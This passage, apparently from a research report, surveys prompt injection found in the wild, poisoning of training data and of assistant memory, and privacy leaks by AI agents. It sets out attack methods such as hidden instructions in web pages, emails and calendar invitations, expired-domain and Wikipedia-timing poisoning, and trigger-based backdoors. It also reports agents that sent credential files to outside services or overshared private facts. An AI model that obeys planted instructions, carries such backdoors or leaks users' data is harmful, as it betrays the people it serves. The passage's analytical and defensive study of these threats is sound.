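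Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text that asked assistants to change their tone. Others asked AI systems to add helpful context to a summary, promote a business or stay away from the site. Google found a small number that tried to steal data, but these were crude, and the one it described was a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Some pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to work.

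Injections that Google classed as malicious increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of malicious injections or their share of all injections, so the increase doesn't show how large the problem is.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude pages that only discussed injections. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The injections came from only 285 hosts.

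The team added more examples from Shodan and Censys, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. An injection could have more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
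| Expose AI bots, for example in online forms | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the assistant's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

How many of these injections are malicious depends on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and data theft as offensive, and disruption alone accounts for 58 per cent of the injections. But about four in five of the injections from Common Crawl were in material from the sites' own operators. A site owner who tells a visiting bot to return random numbers may only want to stop AI companies from copying the site. Counting only data theft and attempts to run destructive commands leaves at most 170 cases, or about 1 per cent. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted only the assistant's standing instructions and four targeted secrets.

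Google's malicious category roughly matches this narrower definition. If it began at a similar size, a 32 per cent increase would mean dozens more injections among billions of pages.

The team also tested whether the injections worked by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the planted instruction in up to 8 per cent of trials. When the page kept more of its original structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. The injections were mostly simple instructions that many sites had copied, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of them. The low rates are reassuring about what was on the web in October 2025, but they are much weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who keeps revising an instruction for one particular assistant.

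Security companies have found more serious attempts by searching for malicious pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with invented comments and a fake discount. Hidden text on the page instructed AI ad-review systems to approve it. The team had reported the case in December 2025 and believed it was the first of its kind. It also found pages designed to trigger payments, leak sensitive information or push a phishing site up the search rankings.

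Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection. But it ranks the attacks by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which ones succeed. It knew of no confirmed case in which a page containing an injected prompt had fooled an ad-checking system in use. Its evidence therefore supports a claim about attackers' intentions rather than about harm. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against the threat.

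In April 2026 another security company, Forcepoint, reported ten more injections aimed at committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that the damage depends on the assistant's privileges, much as Willison had argued in 2023. The number of planted pages is therefore a poor measure of harm.

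### Criminal tools and phishing emails

Most web scans can't see email, although a mailbox assistant can leak more private information than a crawler can. Some evidence about email comes from criminals' own forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, starting at around $150 a month, for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI assistants. Underhill (2026) covered the findings in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

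The calendar tool is the most worrying of these. It produces a meeting invitation with instructions in the agenda to upload the recipient's data and then delete the evidence. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant might read the agenda before the recipient has accepted or even noticed the meeting. The PDF tool produces what looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, and none of the scanners on the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged the example Proofpoint showed. An assistant might not follow the instructions, however. In one PDF, they were in a part of the file that an assistant might never read as text, and Proofpoint considered it debatable whether they would work.

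Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and had not seen them in regular or large-scale use. An advertisement on a criminal forum shows that someone hopes to sell a tool, which is weaker evidence than a buyer using it successfully. By October 2026 there were signs that attackers were sending such emails. The security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as the usual deception aimed at people, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). A criminal loses little by combining the two, since an email that fails to influence the assistant may still fool its reader.

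Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to adopt prompt injection because deceiving people directly still pays well. Google gives a similar explanation, adding that hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. Both expect more attacks as assistants become more capable and more common. If they are right, the small amount of harm so far is partly due to criminals having easier options and can't all be credited to good defences.

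### Has there been a large-scale failure?

None of the hijackings described here, which were made public up to December 2026, was a large-scale failure, defined as one that harms a very large number of people or organisations. The Cline incident comes closest, but even if each of the 4,000 downloads was on a separate machine, it gave 4,000 developers an unwanted but legitimate program, which is well short of that definition. The vulnerabilities in Copilot, Grok and Claude for Chrome had no known victims, and almost all the injections on the web had either a modest purpose or no confirmed effect.

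Under-reporting makes this answer less certain for some kinds of harm than for others. Victims would notice if an attack emptied thousands of bank accounts or deleted the files of thousands of companies, although they might not realise at first that an assistant was involved. Data theft is harder to notice because the owner still has the original. A hijacked mailbox assistant might give its user a good summary while sending a copy of the inbox elsewhere. Cline's users had a better chance of discovering the problem because the intruder installed a well-known program that Microsoft could see spreading.

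Related incidents are evidence that organisations miss this sort of intrusion. The Indian Express reported that when the AI laboratories' own agents entered the systems of Indian organisations in 2026, none of those organisations detected it. They learned of it because the laboratories reviewed their own records and told CERT-In. A criminal who had hijacked an assistant would have no reason to report the intrusion.

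Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million test prompts containing fake passwords, keys and links, and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reported results suggesting that intruders had obtained data from at least three providers. The intruders stole a couple of hundred keys to fake Amazon cloud accounts, tried some within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests with them. This was a theft from companies that run AI models, so it doesn't count as a hijacking. But the same systems were also processing real customers' prompts, which the intruders almost certainly copied too. The thefts might have gone unnoticed without the planted keys, which those customers didn't have.

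The number of known hijackings with victims is therefore a minimum, and nobody can reliably estimate how many are missing. A large, visible disaster would probably have been noticed. A large but quiet theft of private data through assistants is harder to rule out, especially if many users each lost a little.

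## What became of the data-poisoning warning?

Experiments since 2023 have shown that data poisoning can take far fewer planted documents than researchers had assumed. There still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider poisoning the training data of a major commercial model. But companies are already using a milder form of poisoning, trying to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memory of people's assistants.

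### How planted text can reach every user

Developers take most of a language model's training text from the public web and use it in a first stage called pretraining. Programs called crawlers save copies of web pages. Other software extracts the readable text and discards pages that look repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. The remaining text is far too much for people to check. Training on it adjusts the model's parameters. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller and usually private set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools.

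A web page with injected instructions affects only people whose assistant reads it, and usually only for that conversation. Text planted in the pretraining data can change the model's parameters, which all of its users share. The attacker may have to wait months for the model to be released and can't be sure the text got through the filters. But if it did, the developer can't simply delete its effect from the finished model, and may have to train a new one from scratch.

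A poisoner can also hide the change by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

### The study behind the 2023 warning

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the study that prompted the warning, examined how an outsider could get anything into the training data at all. Florian Tramèr was one of the researchers who worked on it. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the data and studied what would happen next.

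Their first method used expired domain names. Many image collections are too large or legally awkward to distribute, so their publishers release a list of web addresses with captions and leave developers to download the images. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. They bought six domains from each of ten datasets, logged requests to them for six months, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

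The second method was to time edits to Wikipedia. Developers normally train on the site's regular snapshots instead of the live pages. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves whatever is on a page when the software copies it. The software copied articles in a regular order, so the team could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot copies of 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles, though they expected that a real attacker would manage less because of editing limits and bans.

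The researchers didn't poison any public dataset. Their domains returned an error message instead of an image, and they didn't edit Wikipedia. They did replace 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, which made a model misidentify a chosen image in 60 per cent of attempts. That model matched images with captions and didn't generate text, so the $60 figure isn't the price of corrupting an assistant. The Wikipedia estimate covers only getting text into a dataset, not its effect on a model.

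Carlini and his colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method. In a dataset for which they had the original images, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either.

Some of the proposed defences are now in use. A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. Six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Checking hashes reliably exposes a swapped image, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

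For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that trusted moderators could correct it. They had no similar fix for Common Crawl, the web archive used to train many language models, because no trusted original of the whole web exists to check it against.

### Why the number of documents matters

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

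They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. It is also fairly harmless, since it makes the model temporarily useless but doesn't expose anyone's data.

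Souly and her colleagues saw no successful backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An earlier experiment had poisoned 0.1 per cent of its training data. That share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

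Because attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, a bigger training set gives them more places to plant text without requiring them to plant more. If they needed a fixed percentage, bigger training sets would protect bigger models. One likely reason the number stays nearly constant is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The team found a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

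ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents can create a backdoor in a model "of any size". The experiment doesn't support that, because its largest model had 13 billion parameters and leading commercial models are much larger. Souly and her colleagues also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

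### Can poison survive filtering and post-training?

Two studies from 2026 address these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages, then ran the pages through the software used to prepare an open dataset.

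1. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages.
2. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.
3. The filters then kept 5.5 per cent of the pages on which a planted comment had survived.

Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13 per cent. Graf and her colleagues concluded that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which they considered feasible with automated commenting.

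However, this combines results from two different attacks. The figure of 250 comes from long documents full of gibberish, while the planted comments were readable questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would create a backdoor, or that the gibberish documents would pass the same filters. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Graf's team found that this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the planted claims largely intact.

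The team also trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After instruction training on clean data, the difference shrank from 19 points to less than 3. The smallest model kept more of the bias.

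A backdoor in an agent turned out to be more persistent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on partly poisoned data, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer, using clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of ordinary-looking file path that could occur in the user's own request.

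The table shows the results with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned. It gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. The effect grew with model size in this experiment, whereas the company preferences in Graf's experiment faded more in larger models. This may be because clean training on ordinary conversations corrects a general bias but rarely affects a response to a specific trigger. Neither study tested this explanation or used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

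The strongest results also required a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, which in this experiment meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked in the largest model, but on only 1.4 per cent of prompts and in a single training run. So a dangerous backdoor can survive clean post-training, but there is no evidence yet that 250 documents are enough to create a reliable one.

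### Has anyone poisoned a major model?

People are trying to influence training data. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that wants to make future models less useful by filling the web with misleading or corrupted material. According to the article, AI companies' filtering makes this much harder than changing a paragraph on Wikipedia.

The pro-Russian Pravda network has also tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda, according to research cited by ExecutiveGov. Other researchers found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. A chatbot with web search can cite a page it has just found, so these citations don't prove that the network poisoned the chatbots' training.

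The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, and the poisoned agents in Hu's study would have passed an ordinary test of their abilities. The search by Carlini and colleagues covered only one method in two image datasets, so it can't rule out poisoning of the text used to train today's assistants.

### Keeping poison out of training data

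Developers can give less weight to text from sources that anyone can edit. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from a page's main text. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners can also require people to log in before they comment.

Filtering out the poison itself is difficult because an attack may need so little of it. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 99 per cent of them, 250 still get through. Hu and colleagues found that poison usually worked better when written as ordinary prose than as sample conversations. Ordinary prose also gives a filter less to detect.

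The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes further defences that reduce the influence of suspicious examples during training or look for backdoors afterwards. Both kinds require access to the model's internals, and looking for backdoors also requires a small set of clean data. The company that built the model may have both, but most of its customers don't. Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu's team consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run.

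### Poisoning an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and use them in later conversations. An outsider who adds a false entry to this memory can influence one user's assistant for weeks or months without changing the model.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were attempting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary that also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Freely available tools for creating the buttons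 probably helped the practice spread.

The 50 requests were real attempts against live products, but Microsoft identified no victims and didn't say how many people clicked or received biased advice. It demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which then appeared among an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source, but said results varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier was also invented.

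Better role tags wouldn't stop this method, because the planted instruction arrives in the user's own message. Even a model that followed its tags perfectly would treat the instruction as coming from the user. An assistant could instead ask the user to confirm before it saves anything from a link.

Microsoft says it filters known injection patterns in Copilot and could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported. Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete individual entries or turn the feature off, and most other assistants have a page that lists saved memories. Deleting a planted entry is much easier than removing a backdoor from a model's parameters, but the user has to think to look for it. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation. That may help, although an assistant can give plausible reasons for choosing a company without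 mentioning the entry that put it first.

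## What private information leaks when nobody attacks?

Assistants can expose private information without an attack. In August 2025, more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, some of them about users' health, turned up in search engines because of the way Grok's "share" button worked. Private data can get out in four ways: the company that runs the assistant may keep conversations and reuse them, the product may publish or mishandle them, the assistant may pass something on to the wrong person, or the model may repeat text from its training data. Companies already know how to avoid careless publication and how to store less data. Stopping an assistant from telling people things they shouldn't know is harder, and even the most careful models still do it in recent tests.

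### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations on its own servers and normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to keep chats that might serve as evidence. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, agreed in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to keep all the output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

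In January, Wang had refused to order OpenAI to preserve chats wholesale, and had asked whether it could set aside the ones users wanted deleted or make them anonymous. By May, she wrote, the company still hadn't said whether it would set them aside without an order.

The order covered free accounts and the Plus, Pro and Team plans. According to VentureBeat, it also covered temporary chats, which people use because they don't want a lasting record. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers with a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI said it held the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

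OpenAI challenged the order and lost in June, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, according to TechRound. Chats it had already saved remained accessible, and it still had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged, as Willison (2025) noted in *23rd October 2025*.

There is no sign that a stranger read the deleted chats, so users lost control of their data without any known leak. But the case shows that pressing delete does not guarantee deletion. OpenAI objected to the order but still had to keep the chats for more than four months because it had received them.

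### Chats in search results and a broken safeguard

Grok's share button created a web page for a conversation so the user could send someone a link. xAI left those pages open to search engines and didn't warn users, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. The chats included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Forbes, which broke the story, contacted two users, and neither had known their chats were public.

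OpenAI had recently faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Google indexed more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, although users had to tick a box to make a chat searchable and a notice warned them of the risk. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" in a statement quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. The company removed the feature and worked to get the pages out of search engines. Meta's AI app put shared chats in a public feed, and many users didn't realise that either.

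Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the BBC that AI chatbots were "a privacy disaster in progress". The Grok case had victims, so it is at least a level 3 incident on the severity scale. It is debatable whether it counts as a large-scale failure, because nobody has said how many people wrote the 370,000 conversations, and Nolan put the number of sensitive prompts in the hundreds. The language model also had nothing to do with the mistake. Website owners have long been able to tell search engines to ignore a page, so xAI could have prevented most of the exposure with a small change.

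Companies can label emails as confidential and set a rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing them, but in early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway. Microsoft confirmed this to customers, and Underhill (2026) reported it in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) says Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

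Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems, but TechInformed found that Microsoft hadn't disclosed in its incident notices how many customers or emails were involved. Both folders are part of a user's own mailbox, so Copilot was probably summarising messages for people who could already read them. The companies had still lost control over which emails an AI system processed.

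### Contextual integrity

A confidential label works only if somebody can say in advance that a message is sensitive, and many facts are sensitive for some people and not for others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on this in 2004, called contextual integrity. Under her theory, passing on information violates privacy if doing so breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

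*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented user called Douglas Perry, who has mildly high blood pressure and earns $72,000 a year. His doctor needs to know about his blood pressure and his financial adviser needs to know his salary, but neither needs to know both. A list of secrets can't protect Perry, because each fact should be shared with one of them and kept from the other.

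An embedded assistant has to make this judgement whenever it writes to someone, since it may have searched the user's mail, calendar and files to prepare the message. The unsuitable recipient can also be the company that runs the model. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer said it found with its own monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to check proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords and the credentials for an internal human resources system. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When it later found a copy of the project without that file, it collected all the settings stored on the computer, which exposed more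 passwords.

NordLayer sells protection against such leaks, and the article doesn't name the affected company or anyone who misused the passwords. The account is still plausible, because an assistant that runs on a remote model has to send a file to the provider to read it. NordLayer recommends storing sensitive credentials separately, so that fetching one token doesn't expose the rest.

### How often assistants overshare in tests

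Researchers have built several tests of whether assistants respect these norms. They invent a user, fill the user's apps or the assistant's memory with facts, and label which facts are appropriate for a particular task and recipient. Then they give the assistant the task, with no attacker involved, and check the result for facts that don't belong in it.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) ran agents on copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and the coding site GitLab. Mireshghallah and her colleagues gave models a memory averaging 147 facts about each user and had them write messages to people such as landlords and doctors. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents in a workspace with a calendar, a messenger and four other apps. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of these tests, tried 12 combinations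 of models and agent software.

| Test | Size | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 tasks | 10% of tasks (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 46% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 10 users, about 45 tasks each | 15% of facts (GPT-4o) | 69% (Qwen-3 32B) |
| Goel and Gurevych | 117 scenarios | 14% of scenarios (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
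| Guo and colleagues | 936 tasks | 32.5% of tasks (Claude Opus 5) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These percentages can't be compared between tests, and they don't show how often assistants leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other agents had leaked. Guo and colleagues had a language model reword the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that readers could understand on its own.

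Comparing models within a test is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it was supposed to share in 81 per cent of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios and leaked in 14 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the task, at 97 per cent, but leaked in 98 per cent. A model can therefore be useful without leaking as often as Gemini did. A low leak rate can still be misleading if the model often refuses to act. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19 per cent of scenarios, but it refused 42 per cent.

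Some of the leaks are debatable. In one run, the user told Claude Opus 4.7 that someone called Nora wanted a status update, and asked it to check the to-do list and message her with what remained. The agent sent all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. A tactful human assistant would probably have left those out, but the user had more or less asked for the whole list. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements vary between cultures, organisations and individuals.

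Agents leak some kinds of information much more often than others. In the test by Guo and colleagues, they leaked credit card details 17 per cent of the time on average, compared with 77 per cent for booking details and 85 per cent for personal preferences. A card number is easy to recognise and sensitive almost everywhere, but whether a hotel booking is sensitive depends on who is asking. Contextual integrity requires that judgement, and models seem to have difficulty with it.

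### Small leaks add up

Mireshghallah and colleagues measured the share of a user's facts that a model had revealed at least once to somebody who shouldn't have them. For GPT-5, the share rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. When they ran each task five times, the share reached 25.1 per cent, because the model revealed different facts in response to the same request.

If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a particular fact in any one message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is 33 per cent after 40 messages. A cumulative measure can never fall, so the rise for GPT-5 isn't surprising in itself. But it is the right measure for someone with a secret, because they can't take the secret back once it has been revealed.

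An assistant with a long memory can also reveal something the user never told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third conversation shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The assistant can then infer that the user is going to counselling there on that date, and might mention it in something as ordinary as a packing list.

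The researchers built 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In 6 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system, the model stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts, although it had instructions not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. The researchers also tried other models, but none had more than 31 billion parameters, so leading models may do better or worse. A filter that checks each conversation for sensitive statements would miss these secrets, because no single conversation contains one.

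### Do better instructions help?

The evidence on whether instructions prevent leaks is mixed. When Mireshghallah and her colleagues told models to be careful about privacy, the models tended to share either everything or nothing. Goel and Gurevych had more success telling models to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for them, before writing anything. Across three models, this cut average leakage from 52 to 16 per cent of the scenarios that the models didn't refuse. The models also included more of what they were supposed to share.

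The difference may partly come from scoring. Goel and Gurevych scored one message per scenario, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues counted any leak across many tasks and five attempts at each. An instruction that works most of the time would look much better on the first measure. The two studies also tested models from different generations.

Goel and Gurevych also tried using a separate model as a filter to remove suspicious items from each message before the agent sent it. Leakage fell from 38 to 10 per cent. But the filter had no information about the task and often deleted things the recipient needed, so the share of messages that included everything necessary fell from 63 to 23 per cent.

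Another possibility is that models know the norms but fail to apply them. Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked models whether it would be acceptable to share a fact, then compared the answers with what agents built on those models did. They concluded that models look much more careful when asked than they are when acting. However, the agents' scores in that comparison are identical to the task-completion scores in the main results, which suggests that somebody copied the wrong column. If the privacy scores are used instead, GPT-4o still does better when asked (92 per cent) than when acting (64 per cent). GPT-4 Turbo scores about the same either way, and the two Llama models leak less than their answers would suggest. Some models do know norms that they fail to apply, but this experiment doesn't show that the problem is general.

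Developers can also weaken a model's judgement by accident. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained further to be helpful may bring up private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Repeating the training data

A language model can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them later. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2020 paper cited by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, Carlini, Tramèr and others got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. The passages came from public web pages and the team was deliberately trying to extract them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary users come across someone else's details.

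The risk would be more serious if a company trained a model on private conversations, because one user's words might then appear in another user's answer. A provider can only train on conversations it has kept or copied, so the risk of memorisation depends partly on what it stores.

### The digital-rights case

*Artificial Insecurity*, by the digital rights group Access Now, argues that these problems arise because companies put profit and competition ahead of security. It points out that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini don't have end-to-end encryption by default, which lets only the people in a conversation read it. Without this encryption, courts and thieves can obtain chat histories, and Access Now says lawyers request them increasingly often. The New York Times has sought more than 20 million private ChatGPT conversations.

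Assistants can also weaken existing encryption. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, but in April 2024 Meta added an AI chatbot that users can't remove. If one person in a chat asks it for a summary, the messages pass through Meta's servers without the other person's consent, and Meta can use that part of the chat for training. Users can prevent this with a privacy setting, but they must turn it on for each chat. Access Now also quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, on the "root permission problem" of giving an agent access to a whole device. Encryption protects a message between phones, but an agent that can read the screen can read it after the phone decrypts it.

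The case with the most victims involves software around the assistant. The security company Koi found that several browser extensions, many promising "AI protection", were collecting eight million people's prompts and the answers they received. According to Koi, the company behind the extensions passed the data to brokers. This would count as a large-scale failure if all eight million people suffered harm, but the extensions were not assistants, and their owner collected the data on purpose.

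Access Now wants governments to demand better security, particularly when they spend public money on AI tools. Its diagnosis fits the Grok and ChatGPT search results well, since both came from product decisions that a company could reverse. It fits oversharing less well because, although companies choose how much an assistant can read, even a company that put privacy first would currently have to use a model that sometimes misjudges the recipient.

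### What the proposed remedies cover

The most complete way to keep conversations from a provider is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer, but this limits the user to fairly small models. Larger ones need a data centre, where secure hardware can prevent the operator's staff from reading requests. The user's device encrypts the request, and only a sealed-off part of the server's processor can decrypt it. The device can first check which program is running there. Users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the program mustn't keep a readable copy. Access Now praises two assistants that encrypt conversations, Confer and Maple, but says they are still exceptions.

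Other remedies limit how long a provider keeps data. The 2025 court order overrode ordinary deletion and temporary chats, but it had no effect on customers with zero data retention because their data was never stored. Deletion is also harder once an agent has used the data. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have copied a fact into summaries and caches, which can survive after someone deletes the original.

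| Remedy | Storage by the provider | Publication or mishandling | Wrong recipient | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Closed | Open if the user shares a chat online | Open | Keeps new chats out |
| Secure cloud hardware | Closed if the program keeps no copy | Open if the user shares a chat online | Open | Keeps new chats out if the program keeps no copy |
| Short retention | Reduced, or closed with zero retention | Reduced, but published copies remain | Open | Open if training comes before deletion |
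| Temporary chats | Reduced, unless a court intervenes | Reduced | Open | Depends on the provider's policy |

None of these remedies stops an assistant from sharing private information with the wrong person, because it needs the user's information to do its job and writes to others on the user's behalf. An assistant running entirely on a phone could still have sent Nora the whole to-do list. Users can reduce the risk by giving an assistant only the information a task needs and by checking messages before it sends them. Developers can add ordinary software that blocks certain data from reaching certain recipients, but someone has to decide in advance which combinations to block.

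## How well do training and filters stop attacks?

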